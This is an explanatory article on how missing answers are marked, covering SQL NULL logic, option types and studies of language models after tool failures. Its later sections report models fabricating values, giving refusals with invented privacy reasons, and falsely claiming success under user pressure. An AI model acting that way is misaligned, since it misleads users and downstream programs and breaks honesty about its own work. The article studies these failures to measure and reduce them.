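# Missing answers as a distinct, checkable output of AI systems

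## What a missing answer is and what would make it checkable

An answer is missing when a computer system has no adequate basis for the value or statement someone requested. Databases record this with a special marker, NULL, in place of the value. Systems built on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, mostly report a missing answer in ordinary sentences, through the same channel as their answers. The recipient, often another program, has to work out from the wording whether it received an answer.

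A model asked for the balance of a bank account may find that it is zero, which is an answer. The answer is missing if the account doesn't exist, the bank's service denies access or times out, or the model never queries the service. Each of these five outcomes calls for a different next step. A payment program should stop the payment if the balance is zero, but a wrong account number needs correcting, a denial needs someone with the right permissions, a timeout needs a second attempt, and a model that never queried the service needs to do so. Yet a model could write "There is no balance available for this account" in all five cases, and it would sound equally plausible each time. "The balance is $0.00" is worse, because it is true in the first case and invented in the other four, and a reader can't tell which from the sentence alone.

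The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a large language model as an AI model trained on large amounts of text to perform tasks such as generating, translating or summarising text. The model writes its output one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. The bank's developers place a system prompt before the customer's question, with standing instructions that apply to every conversation. The model's training data does not contain the customer's current balance, so the model has to make a tool call. It writes the name of a tool and the inputs for it (here the account number), the surrounding software runs the tool, and the returned data, called the payload, comes back as more text for the model to read. Retrieval does the same for documents, using software that searches a collection and puts the passages it finds into the model's input.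 An agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action, reading the result and choosing again until the task is finished. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding desirable outputs, so the rewards determine whether the model does better by admitting ignorance or by guessing.

### Abstentions, refusals and hedges

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) also uses the bank balance as its worked example. The account service returns a success code with a corrupted value, "#Zx!!". The failure is unsignalled because the service doesn't mark it as an error. The paper sorts the model's possible responses into four types. An honest report gives no balance and says that the service returned something unreadable. An unfaithful refusal also gives no balance but offers a false reason, such as "I am not able to access account balances", even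 though the tool exists to provide them. A hedged answer gives a value with a warning. A fabrication gives a value without a warning, either an invented one like $4,182.30 or the corrupted string itself.

Of these, only the honest report is a proper abstention, in which the model gives no answer because it lacks the knowledge or evidence for one. In a policy refusal, the model gives no answer because a rule or a safety concern forbids it, whether or not it has the information. A policy refusal is easy to confuse with the "access denied" outcome. If the bank's service rejects the query, the model has no evidence and should abstain, saying that access was denied. If the model could fetch the balance but the person asking is the account holder's neighbour, the model should refuse on policy.

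Refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety tend to be worded alike. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, looked for the reason inside the models. They built 213 sets of four matched questions: one about something fictional or otherwise unsupported, one that safety or privacy rules forbid answering, and an answerable twin of each. In all six models, the shift in internal activity between an answerable question and its refused twin pointed in a similar direction for both kinds of refusal (cosine similarity peaked at 0.70 to 0.79, where 1 means the same direction). The features that distinguish the two kinds emerged mainly in the later layers. So the models carry some information about why they are declining, but it may not show in the wording.

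Hedges cause a different problem, because a person can use them but a program may ignore them. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2025), the standard survey of the field, counts a reply such as "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be..." as partial abstention. It cites an experiment in which first-person phrases of doubt lowered users' confidence in a system and made them less willing to accept its responses. A program that extracts the first number from such a reply will lose the doubt. A receiving program therefore treats a hedged answer as an answer unless something outside the prose marks it otherwise.

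Wen and colleagues trace abstention to the query, the model's knowledge, and human values. A query can be ambiguous or incomplete ("What causes the symptoms?"), or it can ask for something nobody could know, such as the fastest form of transport in 2050. The model may also not know the answer to an answerable question, such as what a little-known person does for a living. The survey's human values category covers requests that endanger safety, privacy or fairness, and requests for the model's own opinions. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) illustrates the same division with pairs of questions that differ in one spot. Asking when the film *Casino Royale* came out is ambiguous, but adding "2006" before "film" makes it clear. A model can know who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, but not who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, an invented title. Asking how to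 pick a front-door lock falls under human values, while asking for a weekly meal plan does not.

The survey also expresses the decision as a formula. For a query x and a candidate response y, the system's designer supplies three functions with values from 0 to 1: a(x), the degree to which the query can be answered; c(x, y), the model's confidence in its response; and h, the agreement of query and response with human values. If any of the three is 0, the refusal function r(x, y) equals 1 and the system abstains fully. If all three are 1, r equals 0 and the system returns the response. Otherwise, a function M chosen by the designer, perhaps a weighted average, combines them into a partial abstention. The formula specifies when to abstain, but r does not record why, so a program that receives only r = 1 cannot determine whether to ask the user to rephrase, search for more evidence or take no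 further action.

### Four requirements

A missing answer is checkable to the extent that its marker meets four requirements. The marker must be distinct from any answer, be true, identify which kind of absence occurred, and remain intact when passed to the next program.

To be distinct, a missing answer needs its own output state, one of a fixed set of outcomes that a program can tell apart without interpreting prose. A status field separate from the answer can provide this, for example. Writing −1 in an account's balance field would be ambiguous, because an overdrawn account can have a balance of −1. Missing answers are also hard to identify in free text. Wen and colleagues list five types of expression that models use to abstain, from "cannot assist" to disputing the question, and these are usually found by keyword matching, human readers or a second language model acting as judge. *Training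 Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) avoids the problem by training a model to write the literal phrase "I don't know" in a fixed format, which a program can find by exact match.

A distinct marker can still be false. The status may read "missing" when the balance was in the payload, or "answered" when the payload was empty. Neither error can be detected from the output alone, so checking the marker requires a second record, such as the payload or the log of tool calls, which shows whether the model tried to look up the balance. Sethi and colleagues gave their judge the payload and the tool's declared purpose because without them it could only guess whether "I am not able to access account balances" was true.

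The kind of absence matters because the remedies differ and because different faults lead systems to fail in different ways. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, found that the type of fault affected how an agent failed more than the choice of model did. A model can also be right to abstain but give the wrong reason. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) therefore separately measures how often a model declines an unanswerable mathematics question and how often it correctly explains why the question has no answer. Many tests make fewer distinctions. The evaluation in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* uses AbstentionBench, a collection of datasets that divides questions into answerable and unanswerable, with no category for questions that have an answer the model cannot find, such as very hard mathematics problems.

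A single confidence score does not show why an answer is missing. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, put questions to five models and separated those answered correctly, those answered wrongly and those that were unanswerable. Scores computed from the probabilities of the model's own output distinguished correct answers from the rest fairly well, but barely distinguished wrong answers from unanswerable questions. Readouts trained on these scores reached between 0.54 and 0.67 at detecting unanswerable questions, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A program can use a low score as a sign that something is doubtful, but cannot tell from it whether a stronger model, another search or a different question would help.

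Survival is the easiest requirement for designers to overlook, because it fails outside the component they are testing. Suppose one model correctly records that the query for a savings account timed out, but a second program treats the blank as zero when it adds up the customer's accounts. Later readers see a total with no sign that a balance is missing. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this general pattern, in which an uncertain decision becomes a neat tool call or structured field and the next component treats it as reliable because it is well formed. The paper proposes attaching to each handover a representation of uncertainty drawn from the model's internal state, because a single score cannot show why a result is doubtful. That objection to single scores is sound, but only another language model can read the richer forms of this representation.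 Any ordinary program can act on a field that reads "timed out", as long as each program along the way copies the field.

### Counting declarations

Suppose a system receives 1,000 queries, of which 100 have no answer. It returns "missing" for 90 of those 100 and for 45 of the other 900.

| | System declares "missing" | System answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answer available | 90 | 10 | 100 |
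| Usable answer available | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The system declares 90 of the 100 missing answers, a detection rate of 90%. It also declares an answer missing for 45 of the 900 queries that had a usable one, a false alarm rate of 5%. Of its 135 declarations, 90 are right, or 67%. It answers the other 865 of the 1,000 queries, which is a coverage of 86.5%. Ten of those 865 queries had no usable answer available, and some of the answers to the other 855 may be wrong even though a usable one was available.

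Readers need to check the denominators of published figures before comparing them. Itai and colleagues use "abstention rate" for what is here called the detection rate, which is 90%. Wen and colleagues' survey uses the same term for the share of all queries on which the system abstains, which is 13.5% in this example. The survey's "abstention recall" also includes in its denominator the answerable questions that the system got wrong, because Wen and colleagues think the system should have abstained on those too. If 55 of the 855 answers were wrong, recall would be 90 out of 155, or 58%, while the detection rate would still be 90%.

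The share of "missing" declarations that are right also depends on how common missing answers are. Suppose the system still detects 90% of missing answers and wrongly flags 5% of answerable queries, but only 100 queries in 10,000 lack an answer. It would then make 90 correct declarations and 495 false ones, so only about 15% would be right. On a test split evenly between answerable and unanswerable questions, the figure would be about 95%. A good result on a balanced test is therefore weak evidence that a "missing" flag can be trusted in a service where nearly every query has an answer.

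A program that prints "missing" in reply to everything would pass a test made only of unanswerable items. It would detect 100% of the missing answers, and the test has no answerable items on which it could raise a false alarm. On the 1,000 queries above, the same program would have a false alarm rate of 100% and a coverage of zero. Several of the benchmarks that Wen and colleagues catalogue consist entirely of questions on which a model should abstain, including one of 1,000 questions about recent scientific literature and one of 200 about the elections of 2023.

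The remedy is to include answerable questions and report both rates. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* evaluates models on 8,220 prompts, of which 3,678 are unanswerable, so a model cannot score well by abstaining indiscriminately. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* uses equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. Models do drift towards this strategy under instruction. When Wagner prompted a model to check the premises of questions before answering, it contested sound and false premises alike, with a false-challenge rate of 57%. Applying the same prompt only to questions flagged by a detector trained on the model's internal state tripled the precision of its challenges.

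## NULL in SQL databases: one marker for several kinds of absence

SQL, the standard language for querying databases, has had a marker for missing answers, called NULL, since its first standard in 1986. NULL differs from every number and every piece of text, so a program can tell it apart from a value. Oracle's database is a partial exception because it stores an empty string as NULL. NULL therefore meets the first of the four requirements, but it does not fully meet the others. It does not record why a value is missing, some operations drop it, and queries that combine it with ordinary data can return wrong answers.

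### Codd's null and his two marks

E. F. Codd, a mathematician at IBM, devised the relational model, which organises a database as tables with a row for each thing and a column for each property. In the 1970s he added null as a placeholder for a value missing from a row. In 1985 he published twelve rules for judging whether a database product was truly relational. The third requires the product to handle missing information systematically, with a null that differs from zero, blanks and the empty string and works the same way for every type of data. Codd (1990) explains in *The Relational Model for Database Management* that earlier systems left missing values to application programmers, who handled them in many different ways, sometimes within a single installation.

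The same book splits null into two marks. An A-mark stands for a value that is missing but applicable, such as the salary of an employee whose pay nobody has entered yet. An I-mark stands for a value that does not apply, such as the sales commission of an employee who sells nothing. Anyone allowed to update the salary column can replace an A-mark with a figure, but replacing an I-mark takes special authorisation, because a commission for someone who can't earn one is probably an error. In arithmetic, a number plus an A-mark gives an A-mark, and anything plus an I-mark gives an I-mark. With two marks, conditions need four truth values. Codd concedes that this part of the model has a weaker theoretical foundation than the rest.

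SQL kept one NULL, and database vendors never widely adopted the second mark, largely because of the extra logic it required. Users interpret the single NULL in different ways. For *Troubles with Nulls, Views from the Users*, Toussaint, Guagliardo and colleagues (2022) asked 175 people, about three quarters of them practitioners, what a NULL could mean. Over 85% chose a value that doesn't exist or doesn't apply, more than 60% chose "nothing is known about the value", and nearly 40% chose a value that exists but is unknown. Nearly 35% thought it could be a sign of dirty data or a bug. Respondents picked 23 different combinations of these meanings. They were volunteers recruited through mailing lists and online forums, so the percentages are only indicative, but a program can't choose the right next step from a NULL when users disagree this much about what it means.

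### How NULL behaves in a query

If a balance is NULL, SQL can't determine whether it is below 200, so the comparison yields a third truth value, unknown. The table gives the rules for combining truth values.

| p | NOT p | p AND true | p AND unknown | p AND false | p OR true | p OR unknown | p OR false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | false | true | unknown | false | true | true | true |
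| unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | false | true | unknown | unknown |
| false | true | false | false | false | true | unknown | false |

The table is easy to remember with the values in order from lowest to highest: false, unknown, true. AND returns the lower of its two inputs, and OR returns the higher. A WHERE clause, which filters the rows in a query, keeps only rows for which its condition is true and discards those for which it is false or unknown.

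Suppose a bank's table has four accounts with balances of 100, 0, NULL and 300.

| Expression | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| COUNT(*) | 4 | It counts rows |
| COUNT(balance) | 3 | It skips the NULL |
| SUM(balance) | 400 | It skips the NULL |
| AVG(balance) | 133.33 | 400 divided by 3 |
| WHERE balance < 200 OR balance >= 200 | 3 rows | Both comparisons are unknown for the NULL |

The average is 133.33 rather than 100 because it includes the zero but skips the NULL. The result alone doesn't show that an account was left out. A user can find this out by comparing the two counts, but only if they think to check.

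Arithmetic within a row works differently, because 10 plus NULL is NULL. Darwen (2012) points out in *How To Handle Missing Information Without Using NULL* that adding two column totals can therefore give a different result from totalling the row-by-row sums. If the bank pays a bonus of 10 into each account, SUM(balance) + SUM(bonus) is 440, while SUM(balance + bonus) is 430. The second total leaves out the bonus paid into the account whose balance is missing, even though the bank has a record of that bonus.

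SQL also produces NULLs of its own. The sum of a column over no rows is NULL, even though no value is missing. Codd called this an unwise choice, because null was meant to show that a value is unknown, and here it results from an operation on an empty set.

The last line of the table is the most awkward. Any balance the third account could have is either below 200 or at least 200, so a reader would expect all four rows. Codd knew of the problem and gave a similar example with birthdates. He judged the result "incorrect, but not traumatically incorrect" and thought that warning users against such conditions was enough for the time being. His design also had a MAYBE qualifier that let users request the rows whose condition was neither true nor false. *Relational Algebra and Calculus with SQL Null Values* (2022) goes further and concludes from a similar query that NULL in SQL can't mean "a value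 exists but is unknown", although many textbooks explain it that way. If it did, the query would return the whole table, which it doesn't.

### Why NOT IN returns nothing

The condition "x NOT IN (a, b)" is shorthand for "x differs from a AND x differs from b". If b is NULL, the second comparison is unknown, and an AND with an unknown input can only be unknown or false. No value of x can make the condition true, so a query that filters on it returns no rows, however many other values are in the list.

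Guagliardo and Libkin's *Correctness of SQL Queries on Databases with Nulls* shows how a single NULL can change a query's result. Its example is a small bookshop database with three orders and two payments, one for the first order and one for the second. A query for orders that are NOT IN the list of paid orders correctly returns the third. Replacing the order number on the second payment with NULL makes the same query return nothing. A manager who reads this as "no unpaid orders" is wrong, because two payments can't cover three orders. But the data don't show which order is unpaid, since the payment with the NULL could be for the second order or the third.

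The same NULL makes another query return an answer that the data doesn't support. The query looks for customers without an order, using NOT EXISTS, which is true if an inner query returns no rows. The inner query matches each customer's payments to orders. For the customer who made the unidentified payment, every comparison is unknown, so the inner query returns no rows and NOT EXISTS is true. The result includes this customer as someone who has never ordered, although the payment may well be for a book on the list.

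Aref, Libkin and Martens (2026), in *Time to Move on*, compare three common ways of subtracting one table from another. The first table holds 1 and NULL, and the second holds only NULL. NOT IN returns nothing, NOT EXISTS returns both rows, and EXCEPT returns only 1, because SQL's set operations treat two NULLs as equal while its comparisons don't. In the survey by Toussaint and colleagues, 84.5% of respondents wanted more rows from a NOT IN query than SQL returns, while 78.3% were content with what NOT EXISTS returns. That suggests people expect a missing value not to match, although the bookshop query shows that this expectation can lead to a false answer.

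### The case against NULL

C. J. Date, a prominent writer on the relational model, wants to prohibit nulls altogether. In *What's Wrong with Nulls?*, published by O'Reilly, he uses the example of a supplier in London and a part whose city is NULL. He requests the supplier-part pairs where the two cities differ or the part's city isn't Paris. This pair belongs in the result wherever the part is, because the cities differ if it is in Paris and the second condition holds if it is anywhere else. However, SQL returns nothing. Date concludes that "you can never trust the answers you get from a database with nulls", since users don't know which of their queries the problem affects.

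Rubinson replied in *Nulls, Three-Valued Logic, and Ambiguity in SQL* (2007) that Date misreads his own query, and that SQL correctly answers the query as written. This defends SQL's consistency more than its usefulness. Rubinson agrees with Date that nulls and three-valued logic add a startling amount of complexity. Users have to learn, for example, that "below 200 or at least 200" excludes some accounts.

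One response is to keep NULL and drop the third truth value. Libkin and Peterfreund, in *SQL Nulls and Two-Valued Logic*, show that SQL would lose no expressive power with ordinary true-or-false logic. Aref and colleagues report that the two logics agree on over 99% of the queries in two standard benchmarks, and that users in a study preferred the two-valued version by about two to one. Two-valued logic is easier to learn, but it can treat a lack of evidence for a statement as evidence that the statement is false. In one version, comparing NULL with a number gives false, so "below 200" and "at least 200" are both false for the third account in the example above. "NOT (balance < 200)" is then true, and an account that may hold 50 would appear in a list of accounts that are not below 200.

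Darwen, who has written several books with Date, prefers to remove NULL by redesigning the tables. Instead of a salary column with gaps, the database has one table of people with known salaries, another of people who earn an unknown amount, and another of people with no salary. Each person must appear in exactly one of them. This records the kind of absence more clearly than NULL does, and the designer can add a table for each further kind. But Darwen says that SQL can express the necessary constraints only in "awful" longhand, if at all, and that a query to reassemble the original table would probably be very slow.

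Aref and colleagues, who worked on Rel, a query language without nulls, also split tables so that each holds at most one property, and a missing value becomes a missing row. They answer the objection about speed by letting the database engine store the data in any form, even as a table with nulls, as long as the query language hides the nulls. But their basic split leaves out Darwen's tables of reasons. Someone with no row in the salary table may be unpaid or may have a salary nobody entered, so the missing row is still ambiguous.

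### Magic values

The strongest practical argument for NULL is that without it, designers use magic values, which are ordinary values such as −1 or 9999 reserved to mean "missing". If the third account's missing balance is stored as −1, the average of the four becomes 99.75, and if it is stored as 9999, the average is 2,599.75. The database reports no error in either case. The −1 also looks like an overdraft and puts the account in any list of balances below 200.

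Codd was arguing here against Date, who in the 1980s had proposed "default values", with a designated stand-in for each column. Codd tests the idea on five suppliers, two of whom have "???" as their city. A query for suppliers not in London returns both of them, though either could be in London. Users of default values therefore have to distinguish what the database records from what is true, which is the same subtlety critics blamed on null. They also have to remember a different convention for each column, and these conventions tend to end up hidden in application programs. At least one well-known product of the time used zero for every missing number, which Codd rejected because businesses need zero as an actual value.

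Codd's objections apply to magic values but not to Darwen's design, which keeps absence out of the value column altogether. They do apply to Darwen's final report, which recombines the tables and converts salaries to text so that "70,000" and "Salary unknown" can share a column. A person can read that column easily, but a program again has to interpret words.

### What sound operations require

Date's example shows that SQL's logic is wrong about some queries, but it doesn't provide a general test of which operations are right. In 1984 Imieliński and Lipski, in *Incomplete Information in Relational Databases*, supplied one. They treat a table T with gaps as a description of many possible complete tables, and call this set Rep(T). In the bank example, each possible balance for the third account gives a different complete table. Running a query f on every table in the set gives a set of possible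 results, f(Rep(T)). Ideally, running f on the incomplete table itself would produce a table that describes exactly those results:

Rep(f(T)) = f(Rep(T))

Often no single table can describe them exactly, so Imieliński and Lipski set two weaker conditions. The system must be safe, meaning that users can derive no incorrect conclusion from it, and complete, meaning that they can derive every valid conclusion that the permitted operations can express. SQL is incomplete when it omits the third account from the results for "below 200 or at least 200", and unsafe when it lists a customer who may have an order as having none.

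Whether a system can meet the conditions depends on its marker and the operations it allows. Imieliński and Lipski show that a system with a single kind of null can correctly choose rows and columns, but can't also join tables correctly. Marked nulls, which are named placeholders, make joins possible. If a table lists teacher x for the databases course on both Monday and Thursday, it shows that the same unknown person teaches both days, which two plain NULLs can't show. The tests for choosing rows still can't contain negation. A third system attaches a condition to each row, for example that Smith supplies the nails or else Brown does, and handles far more operations. Imieliński and Lipski consider it mainly of theoretical interest.

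Certain answers are the results that hold however the missing values are filled in. Guagliardo and Libkin explain that SQL can't compute them in general, because doing so is coNP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every database. SQL's designers put speed first. A compromise is to rewrite each query so that it returns only certain answers, though it may miss some. In Guagliardo and Libkin's tests, this added 1% to 4% to the running time of the largest group of queries. Some other queries ran faster, while others ran at a quarter to half their normal speed.

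### Option types

Programming languages have a related problem with null references, which stand for "no object here". Tony Hoare, who invented them, called them a "billion dollar mistake". In Java, a variable that should hold an account may hold null instead. The compiler, which checks the program for errors before it runs, accepts code that uses the account without checking for null, and the program fails if the variable is null when that code runs.

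An option type shows that a value may be absent. In the programming language Rust, a balance that may be missing has the type Option<i64>, where i64 is a type of whole number. Its value is either Some(100), which wraps a number, or None. The compiler won't let the programmer add this directly to a number. To get at the balance, the programmer can write one branch for Some and another for None, and the program won't compile if the None branch is missing. The averaging query on the four accounts, by contrast, runs even if its author never thought about NULL. JSON, a common text format for exchanging data, also allows null without requiring the receiving program to check for it.

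The compiler can force the caller to handle the empty case, but the caller may still handle it badly. A Rust programmer can write unwrap_or(0), which replaces None with zero and brings back the magic value. The compiler also can't check whether None is correct, since a faulty lookup can return None for an account that exists. A related type, Result, holds either a value or an error, and the error can indicate whether the cause was a timeout or a wrong account number.

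### When an empty result means "none"

NULL was distinct from every value from the start, and most of its problems come from the rules for how operations treat it. Adding NULL to a number gives NULL, but SUM skips NULLs. WHERE drops a row if a NULL makes its condition unknown, and NOT EXISTS can return true when a NULL makes the condition in its subquery unknown. Anyone who designs a marker for missing answers therefore has to decide what happens when a later program adds, counts, compares or filters it.

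No marker inside a row can show that a whole row is missing. Databases normally rely on the closed-world assumption, which treats any statement that the data do not contain or imply as false. If a customer isn't in the table of account holders, the customer has no account. Under the open-world assumption, the customer may or may not have one. The closed-world assumption is reasonable for a bank's own list of accounts, but not for a file that stopped importing halfway. If the bookshop's table lacks last week's orders, an empty list of unpaid orders doesn't mean that customers have paid for everything. If it lacks last week's payments, the query lists paid orders as unpaid.

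One remedy is to record which parts of the data are complete. *Query-driven Data Completeness Management* (2014) studies how to use such records, for example a statement that a table contains every order up to a given date, to determine which queries are guaranteed complete answers. A NULL grade makes an answer incomplete if the student received a grade, but not if the course had no grades. The thesis proves that, for a broad class of simple queries, SQL's ordinary evaluation is safe to use once the answer is known to be complete. Without a completeness guarantee, an empty result shows only that the query found no matching rows. AI agents overlook this when they take an empty list from a tool to mean that nothing matching exists in the world.

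## Tool calls that succeed but return nothing usable

Web services attach a status code to every response. A 200 means the server handled the request, while codes of 400 and above indicate an error. A 200 response can still lack the data the caller wanted. For example, a bank's account service might return 200 with an empty list, a null or a string of unreadable characters. Such a failure is unsignalled, unlike a timeout that the service reports as an error. An ordinary program that expects a number will usually stop when it receives "#Zx!!" as a balance, but a language model accepts any text and can carry on.

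### A test in which every tool call fails

Sethi and colleagues built a benchmark to measure what models do when a tool call returns nothing usable. Its 1,024 items cover 16 fictional internal systems, including banking, stock control, flights and medical results, and eight kinds of failure, with eight items for each combination. Every item asks for an exact value that only the tool can supply, such as a patient's latest haemoglobin reading. The people and accounts are fictional, so the model can't know the answer from its training. It must call the tool on its first turn, may call it again on the next two, and then has to reply. Every call within an item returns the same unusable payload, so the only correct reply is that the lookup failed.

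A second model acts as judge and sorts the replies into the four types from the bank-balance example: honest reports, unfaithful refusals (which give a false reason for withholding the value), hedged answers and fabrications. The benchmark's main measure, the dishonest rate, combines two of these:

dishonest rate = (fabrications + unfaithful refusals) / all replies

In 336 of the items, the question asked for something outside the tool's stated purpose, so a refusal could be truthful. For example, if a tool returns only balances and the customer asks for an interest rate, "I can't look up interest rates" is true. Sethi and colleagues therefore based their main results on the other 688 items.

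The deployment prompt, written like a company's standing instructions, directs the model to base its answer on the value the tool returns. With this prompt, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 96 fabrications and one unfaithful refusal in 688 replies, a dishonest rate of 14.10%. Without that instruction, it produced 58 fabrications and 12 unfaithful refusals, or 10.17%. The judge found only one hedged answer in 5,111 replies across the study.

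The kind of failure made far more difference than the prompt. Each percentage in the table is the dishonest rate over 86 replies.

| What the tool returned | Status | Without the instruction | Deployment prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | ok | 30.2% | 45.3% |
| Unreadable characters | ok | 16.3% | 23.3% |
| Old data or an unavailable value | ok | 7.0% | 18.6% |
| Data without the requested field | ok | 11.6% | 14.0% |
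| No data | ok | 5.8% | 8.1% |
| A response cut off before the value | ok | 8.1% | 3.5% |
| Server error | error | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Timeout | error | 1.2% | 0.0% |

Under the deployment prompt, the model gave no dishonest replies to the 172 signalled failures, but 18.8% of its replies to the six unsignalled types were dishonest. The overall rate of 14.10% therefore partly reflects the benchmark's mix of failures. A service with more timeouts and fewer redactions would have a lower rate.

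The redacted and corrupted payloads were the worst, and both have something in the place where the value should be. The 45.3% doesn't separate replies like "The balance is [REDACTED]" from replies that invent a figure, because the labels count both as fabrications. A person would hardly mistake "[REDACTED]" for a balance, but a program that copies the reply into a customer's record might store it as one.

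Many developers use the system prompts supplied with agent frameworks, which are software packages for building agents. Sethi and colleagues read the prompts of nine such frameworks and found that none has instructions for what the model should do when a tool fails. They tested three of the prompts and found a dishonest rate of 12.06% with smolagents', 13.41% with LlamaIndex's and 24.67% with CrewAI's, which has the most forceful instructions to give a final answer. The CrewAI and LlamaIndex figures come from a simpler set-up, in which the model replied once to a recorded tool call, so they aren't directly comparable with the 14.10%.

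### A required status line

The remedy that worked best was an instruction added to the end of an otherwise unchanged prompt. The model has to begin its reply with a line that reads either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED", and put its answer on the next line. The instruction also lists what counts as a failure, which includes errors and payloads that are empty, null, redacted, unreadable or in the wrong format.

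Because a model writes its output in order, it must choose a status before it writes the answer. Once it has written "FAILED", it is unlikely to go on to invent a balance. The receiving program can then check the first line with a regular expression (a pattern for matching text) such as `^retrieval_status: (OK|FAILED)$`. The program passes on the answer if the line reads OK, and can discard the rest and retry the lookup if it reads FAILED. If the line is absent, the program should treat the reply as suspect, because between 45.8% and 49.1% of the replies without it were fabrications.

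With the status line, dishonest replies fell from 97 to 6 out of 688, or 0.87%. It made 92 dishonest replies honest and one honest reply dishonest. Sethi and colleagues compared the status line with two instructions that required the model to check the payload but named no failure state. When the check replaced the instruction to rely on the tool's value, 4.51% of replies were dishonest, and when it was added alongside that instruction, 6.54% were. They conclude that giving the model a named alternative to answering is what matters.

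That explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't fully isolate it. The status instruction also lists the signs of failure, which closely match the failures in the benchmark. Unless the other two instructions contained the same list, some of the improvement may come from the list rather than the status line. Testing a version with the two permitted lines and no list would settle this.

The status line also worked less well with other prompts, though it still greatly reduced dishonest replies. Adding it to CrewAI's prompt cut the share of dishonest replies from 28.29% to 6.09% on the eight systems that Sethi and colleagues had held out for the final test. The share fell to 3.56% with LlamaIndex's prompt and to 5.81% with smolagents' prompt.

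### What the FAILED line has not been tested on

Between 99.7% and 99.9% of the replies marked FAILED were honest reports. This figure measures whether the text below the FAILED line was honest, not how often the mark was correct. Every payload in the benchmark was unusable, so even a program that printed FAILED above every reply would always have been correct. Some replies had a correct FAILED line followed by a false explanation.

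This benchmark doesn't show how often the model would write FAILED above a good balance. That rate matters most when failures are rare. If one call in 100 failed, a 2% false alarm rate would mean discarding about two good balances for every failure caught.

The instruction counts an empty result as a failure, which would cause some false alarms. If a customer has never placed an order, an empty list is the right answer to "list this customer's orders", but a model that follows the instruction exactly will mark it FAILED. A fair test would pair each broken payload with a good one and include valid values that could be mistaken for failures, such as a balance of zero.

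The measurements also rest on a narrow base. The main results come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model from the same family, although models tend to favour text that resembles their own. One person checked the judge's labels on 30 replies, agreeing with 94.4% of those from the main set, and the judge identified all ten fabrications in the sample. Sethi and colleagues tried a second judge from a different family but dropped it because it never used the unfaithful refusal label. Three other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, also fabricated more under the deployment prompt than under the neutral one, by 6 to 17 percentage points, but they didn't go through the full set of tests.

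FAILED, like SQL's NULL, is limited because it marks every cause the same way. A program that reads it can't distinguish a timeout, which is worth retrying, from a redacted value, which requires someone with the right permissions.

### Newer models and visible errors

*Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar format on newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Each of its 100 tasks gives the model a user's request and a record of a tool failure, such as a missing attachment or a crashed test run. In most tasks, the user also pressures the model, for instance by demanding an answer from a fixed set of choices. The record clearly shows the failure, so Sethi and colleagues' results would suggest almost no dishonesty.

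However, the six models falsely claimed success in 22.8% of replies. The rate was 25.0% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 34.0% for Claude Sonnet 5. Nearly all of these false claims came under particular kinds of pressure. Among the first three models tested, the rate was 85.0% on tasks with a forced choice and also high where the user asked the model to conceal the failure. It was close to zero on neutral requests, which agrees with Sethi and colleagues. Models that receive an error message therefore seem to report the failure honestly as long as the user doesn't push for an answer. The tasks under each kind of pressure had different content, so the wording of the request may not be the only cause.

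A plain instruction to disclose limitations reduced false claims of success to 9.3%. A required four-field format (status, evidence, limitation and next action) reduced them to 0.8%, and no model exceeded 2%. The share of useful replies rose from 74.9% to 98.8%, so the models weren't simply refusing. These results, from a different design and different models, support the status line. However, Zhu and colleagues included no tasks in which the tool worked, which is also the main gap in the evidence for the status line. The people who labelled the replies could recognise the four-field format, and the paper gives no figure for agreement between labellers.

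Training can also reduce the problem. In tests described in its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI disabled models' browsing tools or made them return errors. The earlier model o3 gave a deceptive response 61% of the time. The rate was 11% for GPT-5's reasoning version, which OpenAI had rewarded during training for admitting that it couldn't finish such tasks.

*AgentAbstain* (2026) describes individual cases from later models. When the tool a task required was missing altogether, Gemini 3 Flash made up results without calling any tool. GPT-5.5 reported that the tool was unavailable, and Claude Opus 4.7 named the missing tool and offered the user three ways to proceed. These cases were chosen to illustrate distinct failures, so they don't show how common each failure is.

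### Refusals with an invented reason

Unfaithful refusals were rare in Sethi and colleagues' main results, but an earlier experiment found a way to make them more common. In *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, Singh (2026) gave four older models 30 routine office requests, such as pulling up a contract or checking an employee's department. The tools always returned a success code with one of four payloads: an empty list, a null, an unfamiliar error code in a message field, or a record containing only an ID. A model blamed a restriction that didn't exist in only one (0.25%) of the 396 replies left after Singh excluded runs that crashed or got stuck in a loop.

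Singh then added two sentences to the system prompt, asking the model to prioritise privacy and data security and not to share restricted information. Unfaithful refusals rose to 15 of 380 replies, or 3.95%. In a typical one, the model declined to give a patient's allergy history "due to privacy and security protocols", when the tool had returned nothing useful. Nine of the 15 involved the medical records tool, which only two of the 30 requests called for. The average is therefore a poor guide to the rate in a hospital, where most requests would call for that tool.

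Singh says that nothing in the prompt or the tools marked these particular records as restricted, which answers the possible objection that the added sentences created a privacy rule and the model was applying it. The model had also already received the payload, so the immediate reason it had no allergy history to give was that the payload didn't contain one. A hospital's engineers who read the refusal would look for a permissions setting instead of a broken service.

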